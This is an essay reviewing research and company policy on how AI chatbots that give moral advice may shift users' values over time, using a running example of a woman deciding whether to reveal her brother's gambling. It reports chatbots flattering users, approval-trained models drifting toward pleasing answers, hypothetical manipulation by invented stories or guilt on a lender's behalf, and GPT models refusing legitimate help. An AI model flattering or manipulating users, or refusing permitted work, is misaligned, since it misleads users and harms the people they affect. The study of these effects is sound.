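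In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 1,364 Americans either to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. People's certainty about their own perspective did not build up over the sessions, and the sycophantic chatbot did not make them less intellectually humble than the neutral one did.

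In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This seems to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, but two of their experiments compared sycophantic replies with replies telling people they were in the wrong, and those replies may have made people reconsider.

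After three weeks, people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but sycophancy had weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Turning less to friends and family could affect Dana's moral views more than anything the chatbot says about loyalty. If she stopped phoning her aunt, she would not hear questions her aunt might ask, such as "Does his wife know?"

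### Losing practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that technology can cause moral deskilling, in which people get worse at noticing and weighing what matters because a machine does it for them. Like Covaci's objection to habitual deference, this argument applies even if every answer the machine gives is right.

There is very little direct evidence that relying on AI for moral advice erodes people's moral skills. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual work and narrative reviews. The best evidence of deskilling concerns other tasks. In 2025, for example, researchers in Poland reported that experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22% of the unassisted ones they did afterwards. This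 was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. Spotting a growth is also a visual task, and nobody knows whether the ability to notice other people's interests fades in the same way.

Handing over some decisions might also leave people more time for the ones that matter. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who reflect on their own character could lose technical skills but improve their judgement. It also describes a subtler danger, that people may always delegate the same kind of task first and so lose one narrow skill. Dana might still make most moral decisions herself but always ask the chatbot about family quarrels, and become worse at handling those.

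*Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill does not always mean losing power. Few people can navigate by the stars, and with satellite navigation they hardly need to. Losing the skills people use to work out what they value is different, because without those skills they could not tell whether a chatbot's advice suited them.

### Models and people making each other more biased

A small bias can grow when a model learns from people and they then learn from it, as Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers labelled the sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

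New participants then did the task with this program, giving their own answer each time before seeing the program's. They had answered "more sad" in 50% of cases before using the program. This rose to 51% in the first block of trials with it and 61% in the last. Because they answered first, they weren't copying the program's answer to the same faces. People who saw other people's answers did not become more biased.

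The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3% bias added, it reproduced the 3% bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it output "more sad" every time. If the correct answer is unpredictable, a program can be right most often by always giving the slightly more common answer.

Moral questions may be especially vulnerable to this, because people disagree about them so much. If 53% of people thought Dana should keep the secret, a model trained to give the most common answer would recommend secrecy every time. Language models don't learn in exactly this way, and developers can adjust their answers afterwards. But a model could still give a narrow majority's answer almost every time, and its users' opinions could then enter the next model's training data.

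In another experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One program always overestimated the share, and another was wrong by just as much on average but in random directions. People picked up the consistent bias, and their own bias grew with practice. The erratic program did not make them detectably more biased. People told Glickman and Sharot that an accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. None of these experiments tested moral judgement, but they are the clearest evidence that a person's own judgement can shift gradually over many encounters with a biased system.

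### How small effects might add up

A simple model with invented numbers shows why consistency matters. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much weight Dana gives to loyalty over honesty. She starts at 40, the chatbot always answers as someone at 80 would, and each answer closes 2% of the gap between them.

The first answer moves her by only 0.8 points, which an ordinary experiment would probably miss. After *n* answers, 0.98ⁿ of the original gap remains, which is 82% after 10 answers, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100. So 50 answers take her from 40 to about 65.

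Now suppose the chatbot is just as wrong each time but in a random direction, answering half the time like someone at 80 and half the time like someone at 0. Most of the errors cancel, and after 50 answers Dana would be within four points of where she started about seven times in ten. An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot will affect a regular user's views, because the effect also depends on whether its mistakes are mostly in the same direction.

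The model so far includes nothing that pulls Dana back toward her old view, but her friends, habits and memories probably would. Suppose that after each answer, they close part of the gap between that view and her current one.

| Pull back after each answer | Position after 50 answers | Where she eventually settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 80 |
| 1% | 61 | 67 |
| 2% | 57 | 60 |
| 6% | 50 | 50 |

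Her view stops changing when the two influences balance. If the chatbot closes a share *a* of the gap between her view and its own, and her old life closes a share *b* of the gap between her view and her original one, she settles *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the way from her original view to the chatbot's. If *a* and *b* are equal, she ends up halfway.

If the pull back operates every day whether or not she asks, how often she asks matters a great deal. With a pull back of 2% a day, she would settle about halfway to the chatbot's view if she asked daily, but only about an eighth of the way if she asked weekly. The changes that Lyu and colleagues measured faded at a similar rate, about 1.5% to 2.3% a day if taken at face value.

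The results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the two pulls may be linked. If Dana asks the chatbot more because she feels it understands her so well, and talks to her family less, the pull towards the chatbot strengthens and the pull back towards her family weakens.

Unlike the person in this model, real people may stop listening when an answer seems plainly wrong, or learn that their chatbot always sides with the family and correct for that. The model also assumes that the chatbot has a fixed view. In this model, a chatbot that only echoed Dana's views would never change them, because its view would not differ from hers, but it might make them harder for anyone else to change.

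### People becoming more alike

In the model, the moral views of people who talk to the same chatbot become more alike. Suppose one user starts at 20 and another at 60, and nothing pulls either of them back toward their original view. After 50 answers from a chatbot at 80, they are at about 58 and 73, and the gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 15. The gap would shrink by the same amount if the chatbot were at 30, so even a chatbot with perfectly sensible moral views would reduce disagreement.

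AI models seem to share some moral leanings. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Compared with the Americans, most models put more weight on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each company's larger and more capable models were further from the human answers than its smaller ones. Models from different companies also differed from one another, so using a variety of chatbots could slow the convergence of people's moral views.

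Dana's chatbot, which favours family loyalty, is therefore unusual. Over many conversations, a typical model might be more likely to shift its users' views towards protecting the wife. People who think Dana should have warned her may welcome that. But the same influence would affect people from communities where loyalty and authority matter more, and *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) discusses the concern that models will strengthen dominant values and marginalise others.

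*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that language models could make people's writing and thinking more alike, and that this effect could reinforce itself. Models favour common patterns in their training text, people absorb those patterns, and what people then write becomes training text for later models. The paper describes a likely mechanism and does not measure moral views. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is closer to direct evidence, because people with opposite leanings became more alike, though only on the decision they had just discussed.

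Whether this is bad depends partly on why people converge. If two people disagree about the loan because one of them doesn't know what co-signing means, a chatbot that explains it helps them both. Convergence is more worrying when it happens because their chatbots lean the same way on a question that reasonable people dispute.

### Signs of change in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One sign was "value judgment distortion potential", where a user hands moral judgements over to the AI, whose values could then displace the user's own. Cases range from mild, where someone occasionally asks for the model's opinion on a question of values, to severe, where someone systematically relies on it to tell right from wrong.

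Severe cases were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 of them. A language model rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly lenient test because the scale had only four levels.

In the moderate and severe cases, the model most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. They tended to keep asking about the same situation rather than build up to more extreme claims.

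The researchers also looked for signs that a user's values had been displaced and found none in this sample. They did find people who regretted sending messages the AI had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the researchers could see only one conversation at a time, and they counted a change in values only if the user recognised it during that conversation. They note that people may take years to notice such a change, or never notice it.

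Looking for regret can also miss harm when a person's values change gradually. Suppose Dana slowly comes to believe that loyalty always outweighs honesty. By the end of the year, she won't regret her decisions because they will match her new values, even though she would have been appalled by them in January.

A separate analysis of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated found that the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose from late 2024 to late 2025. Distortion included false beliefs and delegated actions as well as value judgements, so the figure does not measure moral influence alone. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause. Users rated conversations with this potential higher than average, so dissatisfaction is unlikely to deter people from having them.

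### What nobody has measured

No study has followed people through months of ordinary use of an unmodified chatbot, including its mistakes, and measured whether their moral views changed. Lyu and colleagues measured moral judgements, as did Teng and colleagues, but both teams instructed their chatbots to argue for a particular side, and the exposure was brief. Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated advice but measured relationships and certainty. *Who's in Charge?* examined ordinary use but couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

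Long trials are possible. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers reported on attachment, wellbeing and views about AI. Participants found a friendly chatbot less engaging as the weeks went on but became more attached to it, so first impressions may not predict the effects of a month's use. Other studies lasting several weeks, reviewed in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), also looked at social outcomes such as loneliness and how much people revealed about themselves.

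Researchers could test how chatbots affect moral views without exposing anyone to additional bad advice. They could recruit people who already ask chatbots personal questions and pay a random half of them to stop for six months. At the start and the end, everyone would judge cases without help, including some they had never seen, and say what they noticed in each. The new cases would show whether people had changed their outlook or only remembered verdicts, and what they noticed would show whether they had lost any skill.

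Such a trial would have to be large, because the effect could be small. It would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. A trial the size of Kirk's could detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The developer might also replace the model partway through, which would make the effect of consistent advice harder to measure. But if the new model's advice gave loyalty more or less weight, researchers could see whether users' views shifted in the same direction.

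## What developers and deployers owe the people they influence

Changing someone's moral views can wrong them, depending on how it happens and on whether the person responsible took any care over it. It can also help them, as when a friend talks Dana out of a prejudice. If a long trial showed that a chatbot had changed its users' moral views, its owner could reply that parents, teachers and novelists do the same, but that would not settle whether the users had been wronged.

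### Persuasion, manipulation and drift

Suppose Dana means to keep her brother's gambling secret, and the chatbot points out that his wife is about to sign for a debt without knowing he gambles. Dana sees why this matters and warns the wife. The chatbot has persuaded Dana with a reason she could have examined and rejected. She has no grounds for complaint against the company, even if her brother never speaks to her again.

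Suppose a lender secretly pays the counselling app's owner to discourage warnings like Dana's, and the chatbot tells her that a loving sister wouldn't need to ask. Nearly everyone would call this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about why. "Online Manipulation" (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. That definition covers the lender's payment, but it fits the remark about loving sisters less well, because Dana may notice that the chatbot is making her feel guilty and give in anyway.

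Robert Noggle's "Manipulative Actions" (1996) explains the guilt better. On his account, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks the person shouldn't. If the app's owner knows that Dana has no reason to feel guilty and tries to make her feel guilty, he is manipulating her, even if he does it openly.

Manipulation can also lead to the right verdict. The chatbot might invent a story about a woman who lost her home after co-signing a loan, and Dana might warn the wife because of it. The wife keeps her savings, but Dana has still been wronged, because the chatbot bypassed her judgement when it could have simply mentioned the real loan.

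Unintended drift is the hardest case. Suppose training on people's ratings has made the chatbot's advice a little too kind to whoever is asking, and after a year of it Dana gives loyalty more weight than she used to. On Noggle's account this isn't manipulation, because nobody was trying to make her judge badly. On Michael Klenk's broader account, influence is manipulative if the person or company exerting it wants it to be effective but doesn't care whether it shows people the reasons they have. A developer that trained its model to win approval, and never checked what the approved answers left out, comes close to manipulation in this sense.

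Whether or not "manipulation" is the right word, the developer's fault in this case is carelessness. The developer wrongs Dana if it could have discovered the drift but didn't look, or if it found the drift and kept it because users liked the answers. If it looked properly and found nothing, she has been unlucky.

One test for all these cases is whether the influence would survive disclosure. Askell and colleagues include a version of it in Claude's constitution, which says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The lender's payment and the invented story both fail this test. Drift is harder to judge this way, because Dana may approve of her new values once she has them. Her earlier self's objections don't settle the matter either, since a man who has slowly lost his racism would also have appalled his earlier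 self. A more useful question is whether Dana, who was never asked, would have agreed at the start to take advice from a system trained to please people like her.

### A small shift in millions of people

Drift in users' moral views may be too small to matter in any one person and still matter a great deal overall. Suppose a million users each know that a relative is about to lose money, and each has a score from 0 to 100 for how much weight they give to loyalty over honesty. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If everyone above 60 keeps quiet, about 309,000 users say nothing. If a chatbot then raises every score by one point, that number rises to about 326,000, so nearly 18,000 more relatives get no warning.

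None of those relatives could prove that the chatbot was to blame. For any one of them, the chance that it made the difference is about one in 18, and a court would normally require a chance of more than one in two.

Philosophers have mostly discussed the reverse problem, in which many people each contribute a little. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes every victim's pain imperceptibly worse. Each can say that his own contribution made no noticeable difference, although together they inflict agony. A company whose model shifts a million people's moral views can't say this, because it caused the whole shift itself, and its only plausible excuse is that it didn't know.

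That excuse is weak for a large company. With users' consent, it could give a random half of them a version of the model trained on different ratings, then compare the two groups' moral judgements some months later. Detecting a shift of one point on this scale would take about 6,300 people in each group. That is several times the size of the British trial that had people talk to a chatbot for four weeks, but small for a service with millions of users. The developer should run this test on the model, and the app's owner, if it has enough users, should run it on the instruction it gives the model.

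It is less clear who could demand the results. A court could make the company pay each of the 326,000 relatives one eighteenth of her loss. The total would be right, but most of the money would go to people the chatbot hadn't harmed. A regulator that could require the test, publish the result and order a correction would do more good, and it wouldn't have to identify individual victims.

The company would also be answerable for a shift towards honesty. Roughly as many more people would then speak up, and most of their relatives would be grateful. But someone who thinks families should keep their own secrets could fairly ask why the company had encouraged people to talk.

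### Five ways to answer

Much of a chatbot's influence depends on what kind of answer it gives. The table shows five that Dana might get.

| Kind of answer | What Dana might read |
|---|---|
| Declining | "Only you can make this decision." |
| Surveying the main views | "Some people would put a brother first. Others think his wife has a right to know." |
| A verdict with reasons | "Tell her before she signs, because she could lose her savings." |
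| Questions | "What would you want to know if you were about to sign?" |
| Applying the user's values | "You told me that honesty matters most to you, so tell her." |

Declining to answer makes most sense on questions like abortion, where a company could otherwise sway millions of voters. It is a poor response to Dana, who was already inclined to keep quiet. If the chatbot declines, she will probably say nothing and the wife will sign.

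A survey of views reflects the disagreement among reasonable people, and it suits what current models do well. In Zhu and Lazar's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 captured more of the philosophers' points when it wrote a checklist than when it analysed the case. But a survey can create false balance. A forum user responding to *On OpenAI's Model Spec* complained that institutions vaguely present both sides when they don't want to look biased, and that this isn't good enough when the stakes are high. The commenter wanted AI systems to separate facts from values. In Dana's case, the system would state plainly that a co-signer has to pay if the borrower can't, and leave open how much she owes her brother.

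A verdict with reasons gives Dana what she asked for, and it could save the wife in time. The reasons let her check the verdict and explain it to her brother afterwards. But people in the experiments followed recommendations without reasons about as readily as those with reasons. A company therefore can't assume that adding reasons will lead users to understand the advice instead of deferring to it, and many people will follow the verdict even if it is wrong.

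Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed the fourth kind of answer in 2020. Their Socratic assistant has no built-in moral values, whether the user's or an expert's. It supplies relevant facts, asks what the user means by words like "loyalty", points out contradictions and signs of bias, and suggests how to carry out whatever the user decides. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) quotes some of the questions it might ask, such as "Is this your last reason?" and "What about this other reason?"

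This takes time, which Dana may not have if the wife is signing tomorrow. Questions also influence people. The chatbot that made people in Hong Kong stricter or more lenient did so mainly by asking questions and raising considerations. "What would you want to know if you were about to sign?" pushes Dana towards speaking, while "How would your brother feel if you told her?" pushes her towards silence, so someone has to decide which to ask first.

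### An adviser with the user's own values

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's artificial moral adviser (2018) goes furthest in leaving the values to the user. She chooses a moral framework, and the system works out what that framework implies, using more information than she could gather and without her moods and biases. It also warns her when something may be distorting her judgement or when she is about to fall short of her own aims. If Dana had put honesty first when she set it up, it could warn her on the day of the loan that her affection for her brother was affecting her judgement.

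An AI advisor that works from the user's own values could help someone whose values are terrible. Carl, the mafioso in Harman's example, could enter loyalty as a value and get advice on whom to punish that served it well. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore want moral experts to program in some constraints that no user can remove. These would stop the system from helping Carl, but the values behind the advice would no longer be entirely the user's, and someone would have to choose the experts.

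Landes and colleagues object that such a system never gives people a reason to question the values they entered. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so they may trust an adviser that starts from those values and feel that they have no more moral thinking to do. Dana would also find it hard to enter her values accurately. She believes in both honesty and loyalty, and she needs to know which matters more here. If she ranked them in a calm moment, with no particular case in mind, following that ranking now could be a mistake.

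A later proposal by Giubilini and others, iSAGE, avoids the form-filling. It is a language model trained on a person's own moral views and past decisions, and it could show her how her values have changed and where her choices depart from them. That might help Dana notice that she always gives way to her brother. But if the system treated her past decisions as the standard for what she should do, it would recommend giving way again.

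### Should an adviser inspire or command?

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai defend the Socratic approach with Hills's distinction between second-hand knowledge and knowledge of one's own, which they recast as a distinction between authority and inspiration. For example, Rahij is an authority if he tells Sonja that it is raining, but a source of inspiration if he points at the window so that she can see for herself. Similarly, an "authority machine" gives people moral instructions to follow, while an "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about.

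They argue that a moral adviser improves people only if it gives them better motives, so that they do the right thing for its own sake. Following instructions leaves a person's motives as they were. If the system went offline, she would be no better than before she used it, whereas someone who had understood the reasons for herself would still have them.

Inspiration also doesn't require the adviser to be an expert, or even sincere. In another of their examples, Rahij likes to joke that Sonja has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. A chatbot could help Dana in the same way without believing or understanding anything, so explaining its help as inspiration avoids most of the dispute about whether machines can assert things.

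The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that understanding leads to motivation. Dana could see why the wife deserves a warning and still not care enough to make an awkward phone call. Landes and colleagues expect questions to make people more sensitive to what matters, but they offer no experiment showing this. The argument also concerns what makes Dana a better person, while the wife needs a warning before she signs. If Dana is more likely to warn her when plainly told to, the wife would prefer the authority machine.

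A designer cannot tell from grammar whether a machine instructs or inspires. Landes and colleagues point out that the question "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is really an instruction, while a flat statement can inspire someone who treats it as a claim to test. The difference depends on the user's attitude, which a company can influence but not control. People who ask a chatbot about right and wrong mostly want the answer itself, and Ethan Landes's later experiments suggest that many would follow it even from a chatbot they had seen give absurd advice. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that inspiration machines go against the general expectation that assistants should make life easier.

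A sensible compromise is to start with what the user seems to have overlooked, and to add a verdict if she asks for one or time is short. The system could tell Dana, "She doesn't know about the gambling, and she's about to sign." That takes a second to read, gives Dana a reason she can judge for herself, and helps the wife more than a series of questions about the meaning of loyalty would.

### What the developers have published

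On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, who would include the wife.

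The passage in OpenAI's Model Spec closest to Dana's case concerns what users would want if they thought longer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. OpenAI warns that a model which decides for itself what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". But OpenAI also considers it a failure if a model aims only at immediate approval. It says the model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to reflect, and raise these where appropriate. The model shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. OpenAI's example is someone about to send an angry email that they may regret.

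Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. The email is one such example, since hardly anyone objects to a reminder to cool off. Dana's choice is harder, because either option might lead to regret. OpenAI's principle implies that the model should mention the loan, but it doesn't settle whether the model should say which choice is right.

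On moral questions, the October 2025 version had the model describe the significant views fairly where people disagree, but say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. That version also contains what OpenAI calls red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. One is that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation at scale or for undermining human autonomy. This would rule out the lender's scheme, but it doesn't clearly cover drift, because nobody is using the model to cause it.

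The Spec also ranks instructions, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the business that built the app, then the user's. If the counselling app ran on an OpenAI model, "support family bonds" would therefore outrank Dana's request for impartial advice, unless it conflicted with one of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know such instructions exist. It promises to explain the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but only encourages other businesses to do the same, so the promise would not cover the counselling app Dana uses.

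Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it released in January 2026 with *Claude's new constitution*. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and by good values they don't mean a fixed set of correct ones. They worry that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about that person.

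Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and to offer balanced information on questions where reasonable people disagree. It says Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues, but should not create false balance or avoid uncomfortable truths either. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to put human oversight above its own ethics, partly because training may have given Claude mistaken values that nobody has noticed.

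It is easier to tell when a model has broken a rule than when it has used poor judgement, but no list of rules will cover a case as specific as Dana's, which involves a brother, gambling and a loan. A model that relies on judgement can respond to her case, but if Claude told her to keep the secret, it would be hard to show from the constitution alone that it had done anything Anthropic didn't want.

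### How the models behave

OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October revision and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tests so far give some idea of how far the models fall short. When ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed most people's plans in the donation study, it may have been respecting their choices. But an adviser that nearly always affirms people's plans is hard to distinguish from one that aims to win immediate approval, which OpenAI counts as a failure.

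Lazar thinks the GPT models' refusal to help people get around even unjust rules probably comes from the Model Spec, which in his view teaches models to defer to authority. His experiment can't confirm this because it didn't separate the Spec's effects from those of the rest of OpenAI's training. If he is right, a document meant to support people's agency has made the models worse at helping people resist unjust rules.

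While preparing that experiment, Lazar found that Claude was reluctant to help but explained why, and was reassured when he answered its concerns. He takes this as a sign of open-ended moral reasoning. It could also mean that Claude gives way when someone pushes back, and one researcher's impressions aren't enough to tell which. In the more serious cases from the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Claude often judged other people's characters after hearing only one side. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of offering balance, though such cases were rare.

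None of these tests measures whether a model leaves people better able to think for themselves, which both companies say they want. Lazar expects that one of the hardest judgements for models will be when to support a person's own thinking and when to take over a task. He suspects most people couldn't do this well either.

### Can a chatbot stay neutral?

Lyu and colleagues, whose chatbots moved people towards judging actions by moral rules or by their consequences, raise the prospect of "moral engineering", in which whoever sets a model's values also shapes those of its users. This would be less worrying if a chatbot could be neutral. OpenAI seems at first to have hoped for something close to neutrality. Its *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours in the first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024.

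An adviser probably couldn't follow that instruction and still be useful. If Dana thinks silence is harmless and the chatbot tells her about the loan, it has changed her mind. By early 2025 OpenAI had added that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company said it wanted sensitive questions answered thoughtfully, without promoting any particular agenda.

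Balanced answers also influence people. If the chatbot gives loyalty and the wife's savings a paragraph each, it suggests that they matter about equally. Somebody also has to decide which views to include. An answer about the loan would probably leave out the view that wives should have no say over money. Most people would be glad of that, but it is still a moral choice.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't excuse every kind of influence. A company that can't avoid influencing Dana can still avoid flattering her, hiding who paid for the advice, or presenting one side of a disputed question as settled.

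### Who may choose the values

The simplest answer is that the developer should decide how a model responds to moral questions. Somebody has to decide before the first user arrives, and the developer understands the system best and can correct it fastest. Others also know whom to blame if the developer decides. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want to be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. OpenAI can't avoid doing some of that when it ranks instructions and trains a model on ratings.

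Companies also have an interest in pleasing their customers, and nobody elected them. Publishing their principles helps, but the legal scholar Yuval Shany thinks Anthropic could have been more open. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he notes that the company may give Claude further guidelines, and that it is unclear where these come from or which take priority. OpenAI expects competition to discipline businesses that restrict their users too much. That may work because restrictions annoy people, but flattery is more likely to attract customers, and competition may not protect the wife, who isn't a customer.

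Letting users choose the values their AI adviser reasons from respects their independence and prevents one company from making everyone's moral views alike. A devout user and an atheist could each have an adviser that reasons from their own beliefs. But moral advice is often about what the user owes someone else. A user who asks what she owes her sister-in-law could set the adviser to give the sister-in-law's interests no weight.

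The public could choose the principles instead. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time, and the model showed less social bias on a standard test. So the public can write usable principles. But a chatbot has users in many countries, and 1,000 Americans can't represent them. Majorities also make mistakes, and a vote can produce principles that contradict each other, as Dana's relatives found.

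Lawmakers have the best claim to legitimacy in a democracy, and they can bind companies that would otherwise ignore everyone. They are also the most dangerous group to choose a chatbot's moral views if they go beyond a minimum, because a government that prescribes those views can reach people as they are deciding what to do. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, for example, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Laws are safer when they restrict methods, as the EU's ban on manipulative techniques does, or require companies to disclose instructions and test for drift. A legislature can pass such laws without taking a position on particular moral questions.

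These groups could share the decisions. The law can forbid manipulation. Public deliberation can help set minimum requirements that no user or business may remove, such as telling the user when someone else is about to suffer a serious loss. Beyond those requirements, companies can offer advisers with different priorities, as long as they disclose them, and users can choose among them. Dana could then pick an app that openly puts family first, but it would still have to tell her that her brother's wife was about to sign.
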